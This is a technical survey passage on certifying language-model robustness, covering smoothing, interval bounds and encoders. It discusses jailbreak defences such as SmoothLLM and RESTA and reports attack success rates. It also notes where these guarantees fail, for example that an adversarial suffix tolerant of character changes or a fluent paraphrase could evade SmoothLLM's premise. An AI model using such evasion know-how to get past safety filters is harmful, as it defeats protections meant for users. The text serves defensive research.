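A chatbot has no fixed list of classes, so a certificate for one must start from a yes-or-no question. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) ask whether a request is harmful. They instruct a language model to answer only "safe" or "unsafe", then certify this detector on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Their figures for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, therefore apply to its verdicts on requests, not to the answers it would write.

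Under uniform smoothing, each token has a 10% chance of being swapped for a random one. A second model tries to repair the noisy prompt, and the detector classifies the result. Let p be the share of noisy copies that the detector classifies as unsafe. The certificate must calculate the lowest share that an altered prompt could receive, using only p.

The calculation resembles the half-space argument for images. Every possible noisy text has one probability of arising from the original prompt and another of arising from the altered one. The worst detector consistent with p labels as "unsafe" the texts that are likely under the original and unlikely under the alteration. A program can find this detector by sorting the texts by the ratio of the two probabilities and adding them in order until they account for p. This is the greedy solution to the fractional knapsack problem.

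If an attacker changes d tokens, random masking hides all of them in only 0.1ᵈ of the copies. A detector that is right on a share p of the copies before the attack is therefore guaranteed to be right on only p − (1 − 0.1ᵈ) of them afterward. With two changed tokens, the guaranteed share is p − 0.99, so a detector that is right on 98% of the copies gets no guarantee. Deleting 90% of the words would create more overlap, but harmful requests are short and depend on one or two keywords, which the deletion would usually remove.

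Chen and colleagues compensate with a very low threshold. Their smoothed detector flags a request if more than about one noisy copy in 22,000 is judged unsafe. To avoid false alarms, they prompt the detector to treat anything unclear as safe. They acknowledge that measuring such small shares takes too many samples to be very practical.

With GPT-4o as the detector, the average certified radius was 2.02 changed tokens. The ceiling for these requests, even with a perfect detector, was 2.12, because a correct detector has to change its verdict when an edit makes a harmful request harmless. For example, changing one token turns "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake". When the experimenters repeated each request five times, the ceiling rose to 14.6, but the best average radius for a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, was only 6.84.

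They also certified prompts against attackers who can only append tokens, covering suffixes of 6.41 tokens on average. The paper's abstract gives this figure for GPT-4o, but its detailed results list it under Llama-3-8B. Typical suffix attacks append about 20 tokens. A very large radius would be suspicious, since a suffix such as "do not answer this question" can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. A detector that ignores everything after the original request has an infinite radius, but it misses this change.

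These bounds apply no matter how an attacker finds the altered prompt. They are estimated from a million samples per prompt, with a 1% chance of error. They cover token substitutions or an added suffix, but not deletions or insertions elsewhere.

### Certificates that assume a fragile attack

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) try to protect the chatbot's answers. Their defence makes several copies of a prompt, changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and gets an answer to every copy. A judging program decides which answers contain forbidden content, and the defence returns an answer that agrees with the majority verdict.

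The perturbation set is different here because the certificate concerns a harmful request followed by a suffix that already defeats the unprotected model. The certificate assumes that the suffix stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. Once k is given, the rest of the calculation only requires counting.

Suppose a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters at random in each copy. About 98% of copies will have at least six changes in the suffix. If k is 6, those copies are harmless, and a vote over several copies is safer still.

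The support for k comes from experiments in which Robey and colleagues randomly altered suffixes that a known attack had found for two models, Vicuna and Llama 2. For some kinds of change, altering 10% of a suffix's characters cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. That is good evidence about those suffixes, but someone could search for a suffix that tolerates typing errors, and a harmful request reworded in fluent English may have no fragile part. The certificate follows logically from its premise, but nobody can check that premise for future attacks.

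In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found that the premise fails even for known attacks. Success rates declined gradually as more characters changed and did not drop to zero at any k. For one attack on Llama 2, the fitted curve was 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which never falls below 1.3%. They therefore assume only that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters of the suffix have changed.

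On this curve, six changed characters are enough for ε = 0.05. In the 240-character example, each copy is then harmless with probability at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%. By the same formula, a vote over ten copies succeeds more than 99.99% of the time.

There is some reason to doubt that last number, because the theorem needs ε to hold for the particular suffix used in the attack, while the curve averages over many suffixes. If one suffix in twenty survives almost every change and the others always fail, the average is about 5%, but extra copies do nothing to stop the one that survives. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence, and warn that their curves may not apply to other models and attacks. The revision makes the premise more realistic, but the guarantee still depends on measurements of known attacks.

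A certificate can use SmoothLLM's character noise without this premise. Chen and colleagues applied their worst-case calculation to that noise, with GPT-4o as a detector of harmful requests, and obtained an average certified radius of 3.84 characters.

### Filtering the copies by meaning

Random deletions and substitutions damage a text, which lowers the vote for the right answer and so shrinks the certified radius. *CluCERT* tries to keep the altered copies readable. A language model first reduces the prompt to its most informative words. The program then masks some of these words at random and fills the gaps with synonyms. Finally, it turns each copy into a sentence vector, groups similar vectors, and counts only the votes from the largest group.

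The certificate starts from the masking argument. If a prompt has 20 words and the noise leaves two in place, three changed words are all hidden with probability 136/190, or about 72%, so the votes can differ in at most 28% of the copies. The method multiplies this 28% by a factor γ between 0 and 1, meant to reflect how stable the predictions are after the gaps are filled. A γ of 1 gives the ordinary masking bound, and a smaller value gives a larger radius.

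With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average radius was 3.51 words on AG-News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Without the grouping step, the averages were 3.38 and 1.05.

The proof does not fully cover the program. It requires two prompts to produce identical copies whenever the noise hides every word on which they differ. This would hold if the fill-ins depended only on the visible words, but the program chooses synonyms of the hidden word, and "thoughtful" and "polite" have different synonyms. The bound also applies to the votes before filtering, while the program counts them afterwards, and an altered prompt could have a different largest group. In the first step, changing one word of the full prompt may also change which other words the language model keeps.

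SmoothLLM relies on measurements of known attacks, whereas CluCERT's guarantee depends on assumptions about synonyms, groups and γ that the program does not enforce. CluCERT's radii are therefore better treated as estimates than as proved bounds.

### Two complaints about counting edits

Deletion smoothing and the worst-case bounds for detectors show that sound certificates for discrete text are possible, even with large models. The main objection is to their perturbation set. The AdaptDel paper itself calls edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

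One complaint about these certificates is that they count all edits equally. Replacing "bomb" with "cake" uses as much of the radius as replacing "make" with "build", although only the first makes a harmful request harmless. A certificate must cover both edits or neither, so the most sensitive word in a prompt limits the radius for all the others. This is why the maximum radius on AdvBench was barely two tokens, however good the detector.

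The other complaint is that a rewording, like the paraphrase of "I am happy", exceeds any small edit budget. Rewriting one long sentence of a news article can easily take more than eight word edits, which was the best median radius in the CERT-ED experiments. Embedding methods are meant to address both complaints by measuring how far a change moves a vector, so that a harmless rewording could count as a small change and a new subject as a large one.

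## Regions and noise around token vectors

Because a language model replaces every token with a vector, the methods developed for images apply to token embeddings with little change. The first step is a relaxation, which replaces a discrete set of texts with a larger, continuous set of vectors that contains their embeddings. The certifier then tries to prove that the model gives the same answer for every vector in that set.

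### Drawing a region around the substitutes

Suppose an attacker may replace "good" with "fine" or "great". A certifier can enclose the three word vectors in a box with one interval per coordinate, a ball centred on "good", or their convex hull, which is the smallest convex region that contains them (here a triangle). For a longer text, it encloses the permitted substitutes at each position.

Two 2019 papers introduced this approach for word substitution. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues) used boxes, and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues) used a region made from convex hulls. Enclosures are useful because the substitutes allowed for each word multiply into too many variants to check one by one. The film reviews that Jia and colleagues studied had a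 median of 10³¹ permitted variants each.

Both papers used interval bound propagation, which works through the network layer by layer and finds an interval containing every value that each number could take. A small example shows the arithmetic. Let each word have a vector (a, b), and let the network compute

h₁ = max(0, 2a − b), h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), score = h₁ − 3h₂ + 1.

A positive score means a positive review.

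| Vector | a | b | h₁ | h₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| "fine" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "great" | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| A corner of the box, no word | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

All three words get positive scores, so the network is robust to this list. In the smallest box around them, a runs from 0.6 to 1.2 and b from 0.2 to 0.8. Over that box, 2a − b runs from 0.4 (smallest a, largest b) to 2.2, and a + b − 1 runs from −0.2 to 1.0, so h₂ runs from 0 to 1.0. The lowest possible score then appears to be 0.4 − 3 + 1 = −1.6, so the certificate fails.

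The bound is too low for two reasons. The box contains vectors that belong to no word, including the corner with a score of −0.4. The arithmetic also pairs the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, although these occur at different corners, so no vector in the box scores −1.6.

The convex hull works better than the box in this example. The three vectors lie on one line, so their hull is the segment from "fine" to "great". Huang, Stanforth and colleagues pass the hull's corners through the first layer and bound the results with intervals. Here h₁ runs from 0.4 to 2.2 and h₂ is always 0.4, so the score lies between 0.2 and 2.0 and the certificate succeeds. A ball around "good" would need a radius of 0.57 to reach "fine". Its lowest score is about −0.9, so it fails, as the box does.

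### What a success and a failure mean

A proof for the whole region covers every substitute inside it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that the relaxation in any such method may add activations that no real input produces, but must never exclude one that a real input can produce.

A proof may fail because the region includes a vector that no token has, or because the computed bounds are too loose. The proof for the box in the example failed for both reasons, even though the network was robust.

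Training can make failures much rarer. Jia and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers to keep the worst-case interval small, then tested them on IMDB film reviews. Each word could change to one of up to eight close neighbours in a set of word vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart. Their best network, a convolutional one, was certified to classify 74.2% of the reviews correctly under every permitted combination of substitutions. It classified 75.0% correctly against an automated search for damaging substitutions, so the bound was nearly tight.

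An ordinarily trained network of the same design kept 7.9% accuracy against the search, but interval bounds could certify only 0.1%. Adding random substitutions to the training data raised accuracy against the search to 35.2%, but certified accuracy rose only to 0.3%. The certified network's guarantee came with a drop in ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%.

The results also depended on the shape of the region. Jia and colleagues passed each word vector through a small learned layer before drawing the box, so that training could move synonyms into positions that a box fits well. Without this layer, they could certify at most 52.2% of the reviews in their development set.

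A simpler approach would be to give all synonyms the same vector, which would make robustness automatic. In one check, however, the neighbour lists linked 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues studied smaller budgets of changes, such as up to three typing errors in a sentence from a film review. A box at every position would be larger than needed, because it contains vectors in which every character has changed at once. They instead form the convex hull of the original text's vector and the vectors of all texts one change away, then scale it up from the original by the number of permitted changes. If two changes are permitted, the vector for a text with changes at two different positions lies halfway between two corners of the scaled hull, so the region contains it.

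The stretched region also contains vectors in which one character has moved three times as far as any real substitution would move it. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (2025) solves the related problem for attacks that change a limited number of coordinates. The exact convex hull of these attacks is the overlap of the bounding box with a shape like the stretched region, and using this overlap improved an existing verifier by a factor of 1.24 to 7.07 on its hardest benchmarks.

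The typing-error experiments also show why a proof is useful. After adversarial training of a network, the attack failed on 74.9% of the sentences, but an exhaustive check found that only 25.8% were safe from every combination of three errors. The network trained with interval bounds scored 73.1% on both tests. Its accuracy on unaltered sentences was 74.2%, compared with 79.8% for an ordinary network.

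### Attention makes the bounds looser

The networks in those experiments were shallow. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, but got no usable result because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. If each layer tripled the width of an interval, twelve layers would multiply it by more than 500,000.

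Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, adds further difficulties. An attention head scores each token against the one it is currently processing, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. If there are two tokens and each score can be anywhere from 0 to 1, either weight can be as high as 0.73. Interval arithmetic allows both weights to be 0.73 at once, which would make them add up to 1.46 instead of 1.

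Newer verifiers replace intervals with sloping planes, which capture how one number depends on others. The basic step in computing an attention score is multiplying two numbers. If both lie between −1 and 1, their product at (1, −1) is −1, but the plane in a widely used method by Shi and colleagues gives an upper bound of 3 there. The mirror image of that plane gives exactly −1 at this corner but 3 at the opposite one, (−1, 1), where the product is also −1. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows how to choose between the two planes, or search for a better one between them, at each product. Across 1,400 verification tasks on ten sentiment classifiers, this method gave tighter results than the earlier one in most cases. The classifiers included TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, so this line of work still concerns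 models far smaller than a chatbot.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) finds that relaxing a problem can make it harder for a single attention head, although relaxation usually makes problems easier. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard when the query and the other tokens vary over boxes, even with only two tokens. If each token instead has a list of permitted substitutes, an efficient algorithm can find it.

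The lists are easier because a weighted average exceeds a value λ exactly when the weighted sum of the differences from λ is positive. Once the query word is fixed, each position contributes its own term to the sum, so the algorithm can pick the worst substitute at each position separately. It repeats the search for each permitted query word and adjusts λ until the sum is zero. With 20 positions and eight choices at each, this takes at most 1,280 evaluations per value of λ, compared with 8²⁰ combinations.

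This exactness holds only for a single head whose inputs come from known lists. Later layers of a full network receive mixtures of tokens, for which no such lists exist. Ataei also built a relaxation for token vectors that vary within balls or boxes, and tested it on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The relaxation was tighter than the standard plane-based method on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

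### A certified radius that covers no other prompt

Liu and colleagues certify a ball of radius ε around each chosen word vector. They correctly write that this can relieve concern about synonym attacks within the ball, but the ball may not contain any synonyms.

Suppose each token in a prompt is 0.8 away from its nearest neighbor in embedding space, and a verifier proves that the model's answer stays the same for every vector within 0.5 of the prompt's embedding. The proof covers infinitely many vectors, but the original is the only prompt of that length among them, so for prompts of that length the proof establishes no more than running the model once would.

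Edits that change more tokens require a larger radius. The usual distance between two prompts of the same length is the Euclidean distance between their full lists of token vectors. If four tokens each move by 0.8, the prompt moves by √(4 × 0.8²) = 1.6. If 25 tokens do, it moves by 4.0. These distances are minimums because they assume that the attacker always picks the nearest token.

Some papers state a radius for each token and others a radius for the whole prompt. A guarantee that lets every token move by 0.8 at the same time covers all 25 changes, while a guarantee that limits the total movement to 0.8 covers only one.

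Anyone with the table of token embeddings can check whether a token has any neighbours within a given radius by measuring the distances between them. Reporting the results with a certificate lets readers see which prompts it protects. A radius of 0.5 is not enough by itself, because multiplying every embedding by ten and dividing by ten inside the first layer would change the radius to 5 without changing the model's behaviour.

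### Adding Gaussian noise to the vectors

Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise also works on token vectors, with the same formula for the radius as for images. In the earlier example, σ = 0.5 and 90% of the vote gave a radius of 0.64. If the nearest other token is 0.8 away, the region within that radius contains no other tokens. A radius of 1.6 with the same vote would require σ = 1.25, and noise that strong would probably lower the vote.

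*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) argues that smoothing with Gaussian noise does not apply to discrete tokens. Its method instead hides a random selection of tokens from the model's attention.

Adding Gaussian noise to a prompt's embedding almost never produces the embedding of any text. All possible texts can be put in a numbered list, so their embeddings form a countable set. The noisy vector has zero probability of equaling any particular embedding, and because there are only countably many, the total probability of equaling one of them is also zero.

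The certificate is valid even if the noisy copies don't correspond to any text. The theorem concerns a classifier that accepts arbitrary vectors, and it covers every vector within the radius, including the embeddings of any prompts there. The developer uses the noisy copies only to estimate the vote. This requires access to the model's input layer, because noisy vectors can't be entered as text.

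Images have the same mismatch in principle, because stored pixels take only 256 values and Gaussian noise almost never lands on one of them. But rounding a noisy pixel to the nearest stored value moves it by at most about 0.002 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the result is still an ordinary noisy photograph. Rounding a noisy token vector can move it far, to an unrelated word, or return it to the original one. Ordinary training also doesn't include noisy token vectors, so developers usually have to train the model further on them to get a high vote.

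Smoothing works by making neighbouring inputs hard to tell apart. If two token vectors are 0.8 apart and the noise has σ = 0.5, even the best guess at which token produced a noisy vector is wrong 21% of the time. This confusion is useful when the tokens are "good" and "great". If "good" and "bad" are also that close, as they often are in word vectors learned from context, the same noise hides information that a sentiment classifier needs.

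### Insertions, deletions and Text-CRS

Regions and noise around token vectors work only if the altered prompt has as many vectors as the original. A prompt of ten tokens with 768 numbers each is a list of 7,680 numbers, and inserting a token makes it 8,448. Subtraction is not defined for lists of different lengths, so no radius around the first list contains the second.

Padding with blanks makes it possible to subtract the embeddings of prompts with different lengths, but an insertion at the front still shifts every later token, as it does with Hamming distance. If neighbouring tokens are about 1.0 apart, adding one word to the front of a 100-token prompt moves the embedding by about 10. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions as an open problem.

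*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong et al., 2023) splits each edit into a change of order and a change of vectors. Suppose a program cuts or pads every text to 50 tokens, and an attacker inserts a word at the front. Text-CRS treats the insertion as replacing the last vector with the new word's vector and then moving it to the front, which shifts the other 49 vectors back one slot without changing them.

Each kind of edit has its own noise and its own measure of size. The table gives the certified accuracy at the lowest noise setting for BERT on AG-News and for LSTM, an older type of network, on IMDB. Models without smoothing scored 93.68% on AG-News and 86.17% on IMDB.

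| Edit | Random noise | What the radius measures | AG-News, BERT | IMDB, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Swaps words for synonyms, favouring close ones | Total of the synonyms' ranks | 92.8% | 84.0% |
| Reordering | Shuffles words within groups | Total number of places moved | 95.6% | 88.8% |
| Insertion | Shuffles the text and adds Gaussian noise | Places moved, and Euclidean distance between vectors | 93.6% | 82.2% |
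| Deletion | Shuffles the text and blanks out words | Places moved, and number of words deleted | 94.6% | 86.0% |

The synonym closest to the original word has rank 1, the next closest has rank 2, and so on. At the highest noise setting, a vote of 95% to 5% gives a radius of about 115, which would allow an attacker to replace each word of a 50-word text with either of its two closest synonyms. The proof appears to treat the ranks as steps along one line, so that changing "good" to "excellent" shifts the noise by a fixed amount. A program that looks up synonyms for the word it receives would not behave this way, because "excellent" has its own list of synonyms. CluCERT's proof has the same weakness.

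The insertion certificate depends on complete shuffling. If the noise makes every order of the tokens equally likely, an original text and a reordered one produce the same distribution of shuffled copies, so the vote cannot change. Text-CRS also states a separate limit on the total distance words may move, which is at most the length of the text. Inserting a word at the front of a 50-token text moves that word 49 places and the other 49 one place each, a total of 98. The stated limit would exclude this insertion, but the limit is unnecessary with complete shuffling.

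The drawback is that the classifier ignores word order. Judging by the accuracies, this hardly matters for sorting news by topic. It would matter a great deal for a question such as who sued whom, and a chatbot could not follow most instructions if the words in the prompt were shuffled.

After the shuffle, the insertion certificate depends on how far the last slot's vector moves, and the radii are small. Zhang and colleagues measured the distances from 65,713 words to their nearest neighbours. With the LSTM's word vectors, a radius of 0.2 covers about 7% of changes from a word to one of its three nearest neighbours. With BERT's vectors, a radius of 2 covers about 53% of changes to one of the five nearest and 11% of changes to one of the fifty nearest.

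Even these figures are optimistic for insertions, because the theorem depends on the distance between the inserted word and whatever it pushes out of the last slot. That slot may hold an unrelated word or, in a short text, a blank, and an attacker has no reason to insert a nearest neighbour of whatever was there.

The accuracies in the table also aren't for a certified radius of 2. Zhang and colleagues define certified accuracy for the table without naming a minimum radius, and the BERT result for insertion uses σ = 0.5. With 100,000 noisy copies, sampling limits the radius to about 3.8σ, or 1.9 at that noise level. Certifying a radius of 2 requires more noise, and at σ = 1.5 the accuracy on AG-News falls to 91.2%. For the LSTM on IMDB, the highest noise setting lowers accuracy from 82.2% to 71.4%.

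They also tested the smoothed classifiers on texts that had already fooled ordinary models. Average certified accuracy was 79.3% and 77.1% against two attacks that insert words. Each certificate is centred on the altered text, so it shows that the smoothed model classified that text correctly, but not that the certified radius around the original included the altered text. For the original texts, these results are therefore only empirical evidence from known attacks.

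### Suffixes and a combined certificate

An attack that only appends text is easier to handle, because the original tokens keep their places. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) uses this fact to certify generative language models against suffixes. The method, DCRS, first adds a fixed number of dummy tokens to the prompt. An attacker's suffix then replaces dummy tokens, so the original and altered prompts have the same number of vectors.

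DCRS keeps a random subset of the tokens in each copy and adds Gaussian noise to their vectors. Its certificate depends on how many tokens change and how far their vectors move, so it doesn't treat all edits as equally severe.

An example shows why the combination can help. A prompt is padded to 20 positions, the noise keeps five of them at random, and the attacker replaces two dummies. Both replacements are missing from 55% of the copies, so with subset selection alone, the vote shares on the original and altered prompts can differ by up to 45 percentage points.

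If we also add Gaussian noise with σ = 1, and each new token lies 0.8 from the dummy it replaced, the noise distributions around the old and new vectors still overlap by 69% when a copy keeps one replacement and by 57% when it keeps both. The largest possible difference in vote shares drops to about 15 points, so a certificate would need a gap of 29 points between the top two answers instead of 89.

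The Gaussian noise helps less when the new tokens are farther from the dummies. At a distance of 5, the clouds around a single replacement would overlap by only about 1%, and the noise would add almost nothing. A guarantee against every suffix of a given length must cover the token farthest from the dummy, because the attacker may choose it. The guarantee therefore needs a displacement bound, an upper limit on how far any allowed change can move the text's embedding. Because the vocabulary is finite, a program can calculate this limit exactly by measuring the distance from the dummy to every token.

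With such a limit, the result applies to prompts and covers every suffix that fits in the padding. Longer suffixes are outside the perturbation set. The natural comparison is the discrete smoothing of Chen and colleagues, which certified suffixes of 6.41 tokens on average for a detector of harmful requests. Gaussian noise is worth adding only if it certifies longer suffixes at the same accuracy.

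*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations* (2026) also combines discrete and continuous noise, but for safety filters that read text together with an image. It certifies robustness to token changes in the text and continuous changes in the image. The vectors near an image are themselves images, so the continuous part of the guarantee does not cover empty regions.

### Embedding noise as a defence without a proof

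Adding noise to token vectors can also help defend a model without certifying anything. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes RESTA, a defence that runs a chatbot on ten noisy copies of the user's prompt. RESTA chooses each of the first 20 tokens of the answer by a vote across the copies, and the model then writes the rest from the clean prompt. The idea is that an answer that opens with a refusal usually continues as one.

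The main results are for Vicuna-13B. Suffixes found by an automated search succeeded 94% of the time without a defence, 9% with noise of σ = 0.8 and 2% with σ = 1.0. Attacks in which another language model rewrites the request in ordinary English were harder to stop. At σ = 1.0, their success rate fell from 84.1% to 30.4%, but the model's score on a test of following exact instructions also fell, from 47% to 27.5%.

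SmoothLLM, which changes characters instead of vectors, reduced the success rate of the suffix attacks to 7%, but that of the rewritten requests only to 65.8%. Its score for following instructions was 24%. So noise on vectors seems to disturb the meaning of a prompt less than random character changes.

These percentages describe attack prompts from a public collection, which were not designed to defeat RESTA. The smoothing theorem also cannot provide a certificate for the reported settings. These settings use the noise that preserved the most meaning, which makes each token's vector longer or shorter but keeps it on the same line. Two tokens whose vectors lie on different lines therefore never produce the same noisy copy, and the theorem guarantees nothing unless the noisy copies overlap.

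### Can vector changes stand in for rewordings?

If moving a vector by some distance had the same effect as a given rewording, one could draw conclusions about texts by studying their vectors. Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) test this idea in *PerturbScore*. They alter a text, measure how much the model's output changes, and search for the smallest shift in the vectors that has a similar effect. Then they train a second network to predict the size of that shift from the original and altered words.

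One example shows why counting edits isn't enough. BERT classified a news item about a recall of Apple laptop batteries as science and technology with full confidence. When an attack program changed five words, BERT switched to business with 81% confidence, but five random word changes left it at 90% confidence in the original label. A distance that matched the model's behaviour would rank the attack's changes as larger than the random ones.

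Li and colleagues conclude that the correspondence exists and that a network can learn it. However, they assume from the start that the model satisfies a Lipschitz bound and that a matching vector change exists, and they discard texts for which the search overshoots. The matched distance can also be much smaller than the distance the words' vectors moved, because the search looks for the most damaging direction. For example, a shift of 0.3 may do as much harm as a rewording whose vectors moved by 3. A certificate of radius 0.5 would not cover that rewording, even though its matched distance is only 0.3.

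The method can rank changes by severity, but it cannot extend a certificate to new texts. Measuring the matched distance requires running the model on the altered text, which already gives the model's answer for that text. Predicting the distance avoids this step but can give the wrong value.

*Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) looked for a similar link with whole paraphrases. Fu and Barez gave Llama-2-13b-chat 100 requests, each with ten paraphrases, and compared their vectors halfway through the model. Paraphrases that led to the worst answers tended to lie farther from the original request. The rank correlation between distance and loss of quality was 0.36, so distance accounts for only about 13% of the variation in rank.

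They then trained the model with shifts to its hidden vectors. An inner loop searches for the largest shift that barely changes how well the model predicts a good answer, and an outer loop trains the model to answer well despite that shift. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the model's win rate against a reference answer on the worst paraphrases by 0.5 to 4 percentage points.

The gain shows that training on shifted vectors can help with real paraphrases, even though those vectors need not correspond to any text. A loose correspondence can be enough for training, which only has to help on average. A proof about paraphrases would need a bound that holds for every one of them, and a correlation of 0.36 is weak enough that a harmful paraphrase could still lie close to the original.

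## Sentence encoders and when a certificate carries back to text

Sentence encoders avoid the problem that insertions cause for token vectors, because they turn a ten-word prompt and an eleven-word prompt into vectors of the same length, say 384 numbers, which can be subtracted from each other. The methods developed for images can then certify a ball of radius R around the prompt's vector. This tells us something about prompts only if we also know which prompts have vectors inside that ball.

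### The displacement bound

Let E be the encoder and x the original prompt. A displacement bound is a number D such that

‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ ≤ D for every text x′ in the perturbation set.

If D is smaller than R, every permitted text embeds inside the ball, where the answer is constant, so the certificate covers the whole perturbation set. If D is larger than R, the certificate is still valid for vectors in the ball, but some permitted texts may embed outside it, so the certificate does not cover the whole set.

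*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* proves a version of this for randomized smoothing. Its method, CISS, adds Gaussian noise to the text's encoding, so the radius R has the same formula as for images. The theorem also requires every permitted text's encoding to lie within R of the original encoding.

Suppose the vote gives a certified radius of R = 0.64, and changing one word never moves the encoding by more than 0.3. By the triangle inequality, two changes move it by at most 0.6, so the certificate covers every text that differs from the prompt in up to two words. Three changes could move it by as much as 0.9, so the certificate does not cover them, although the answer may well stay the same.

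The limit of 0.3 has to hold for changes to every intermediate text, not just the original prompt. A developer who measures only single-word changes to the original prompt has a bound for the first change only, because the second change starts from a different text and could move the vector by more than 0.3.

One can also write this as a Lipschitz argument. If an encoder's Lipschitz constant is L, a radius of R around the encoding gives a radius of R/L around the input. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) proves this for images. (Its theorem attaches L to the classifier that follows the encoder, but the proof uses the encoder's constant, which is the one the argument requires.) In the example above, the input distance is the number of changed words, L is 0.3 and R is 0.64, so the input radius is about 2.1, which again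 allows two changes.

To save time, Zeng and colleagues added the noise after the encoder, which then had to run only once per image. This cut the time to certify a small photograph from about 12 seconds to 8. They built the encoder from orthogonal layers, which gave it a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the radius carried back to the image unchanged. The constant relates two Euclidean distances because image pixels already form a vector. For a text encoder, it would have to relate a Euclidean distance to a number of edits, and ordinary sentence encoders come with no such constant.

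A displacement bound requires either a calculation for every text in a finite list or a proof about the encoder. Measuring a sample of edits isn't enough. Even if the largest movement among a thousand paraphrases is 0.3, the next paraphrase could move the vector by 0.7.

### Computing the bound inside the classifier

CISS obtains its proof from interval bound propagation. The perturbation set contains every combination of listed synonyms. For each coordinate of the encoding, the program finds a lower limit l and an upper limit u that hold for all the combinations, then takes the larger of the two distances from the original value s. The displacement bound is the length of the vector of these distances:

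D = √( Σ max(u − s, s − l)² ).

For instance, suppose the encoding is (0.5, 0.2) and the intervals are 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.6. The largest movements are 0.2 and 0.4, so D = √(0.04 + 0.16), or about 0.45. A certificate with a radius of 0.64 exceeds D, so it covers every combination of synonyms without the program having to list them.

Interval bounds become useless in a deep network, as the attempt with BERT showed. CISS avoids this by using them only on its encoder, a shallow convolutional network for which they stay reasonably tight. A second small network converts the noisy vector into a suitable input for BERT, which classifies it. BERT's depth doesn't matter here because smoothing requires no assumptions about the network behind it.

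Training pushes the displacement bound D below the certified radius R by penalising the encoder whenever D comes too close to R. The encoder learns to give synonyms similar vectors, while the classifier learns to withstand the noise. The amount of noise then makes little difference. In a quick test on YELP, a collection of business reviews, certified accuracy stayed between 90.1% and 90.5% as σ rose from 0.5 to 4, presumably because the encoder can spread its vectors further apart as the noise grows.

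| Method | Certified accuracy, YELP | Certified accuracy, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds on a shallow network | 83.81% | 68.60% |
| SAFER, which smooths by swapping random synonyms | 80.63% | 69.20% |
| CISS | 90.58% | 76.45% |

All three methods used the same synonym table, with no limit on the number of replaced words. Each CISS certificate used 30,000 noisy copies and has at most a 0.1% chance of error. Under an automated search for damaging synonyms, CISS kept 91.72% accuracy on YELP and 78.29% on IMDB. No proof about this classifier could certify higher accuracy than that, and the certified figures are close to these limits.

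CISS also did fairly well against attacks that combined synonyms with changes outside the perturbation set. On YELP, it classified 80.7% of reviews correctly when an attacker also rewrote their syntax, and 83.1% when the attacker also repeated and deleted words. The displacement bound doesn't cover the added changes, so these results show how CISS did against two attacks but don't guarantee robustness to such changes.

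### An encoder outside the model

In CISS, the encoder is part of the classifier, and the rest of the classifier receives only the text's vector. Two texts with the same vector must therefore get the same answer, and any text whose vector is in the certified ball must get the certified answer.

A chatbot reads the prompt itself. Someone could still run the prompt through a separate sentence encoder and look for a certified ball around the resulting vector, but the chatbot never sees that vector. Its answer is a function of the embedding only if

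E(x) = E(x′) implies M(x) = M(x′) for all texts x and x′,

where M(x) is the model's answer. When this holds, there is a function g for which M(x) = g(E(x)), and one can at least ask whether g is constant on a ball. When it fails, some vector has two answers, and a statement about "the answer at this vector" has no meaning. An encoder that ignores everything after the first few hundred tokens breaks the condition for any chatbot that reads further.

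Meeting the condition guarantees very little. If an encoder gives every text its own vector, the condition holds for every model, including one that looks up randomly chosen answers in a fixed table. The function g is then that table indexed by vectors, and its output may change abruptly between vectors that are very close. Six stray words can switch a chatbot from refusing a request to complying, and a sentence encoder may place the prompts with and without those words close together because they share a topic.

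So a certificate through an outside encoder also needs either a proof that g changes slowly or a smoothing procedure that makes it change slowly. Smoothing requires answers at noisy vectors, but the chatbot accepts only text, so the procedure would first have to turn each noisy vector back into a prompt. The certificate would then apply to this whole procedure instead of the original chatbot.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, recommend a simpler arrangement, in which a small classifier with its own encoder sits in front of the chatbot as a filter. If the filter classifies a question as sensitive, it sends the question to a fixed set of rules instead of the chatbot. The encoder is part of the filter, so certificates for the filter's verdicts make sense. They don't guarantee anything about how the chatbot responds to prompts that the filter lets through.

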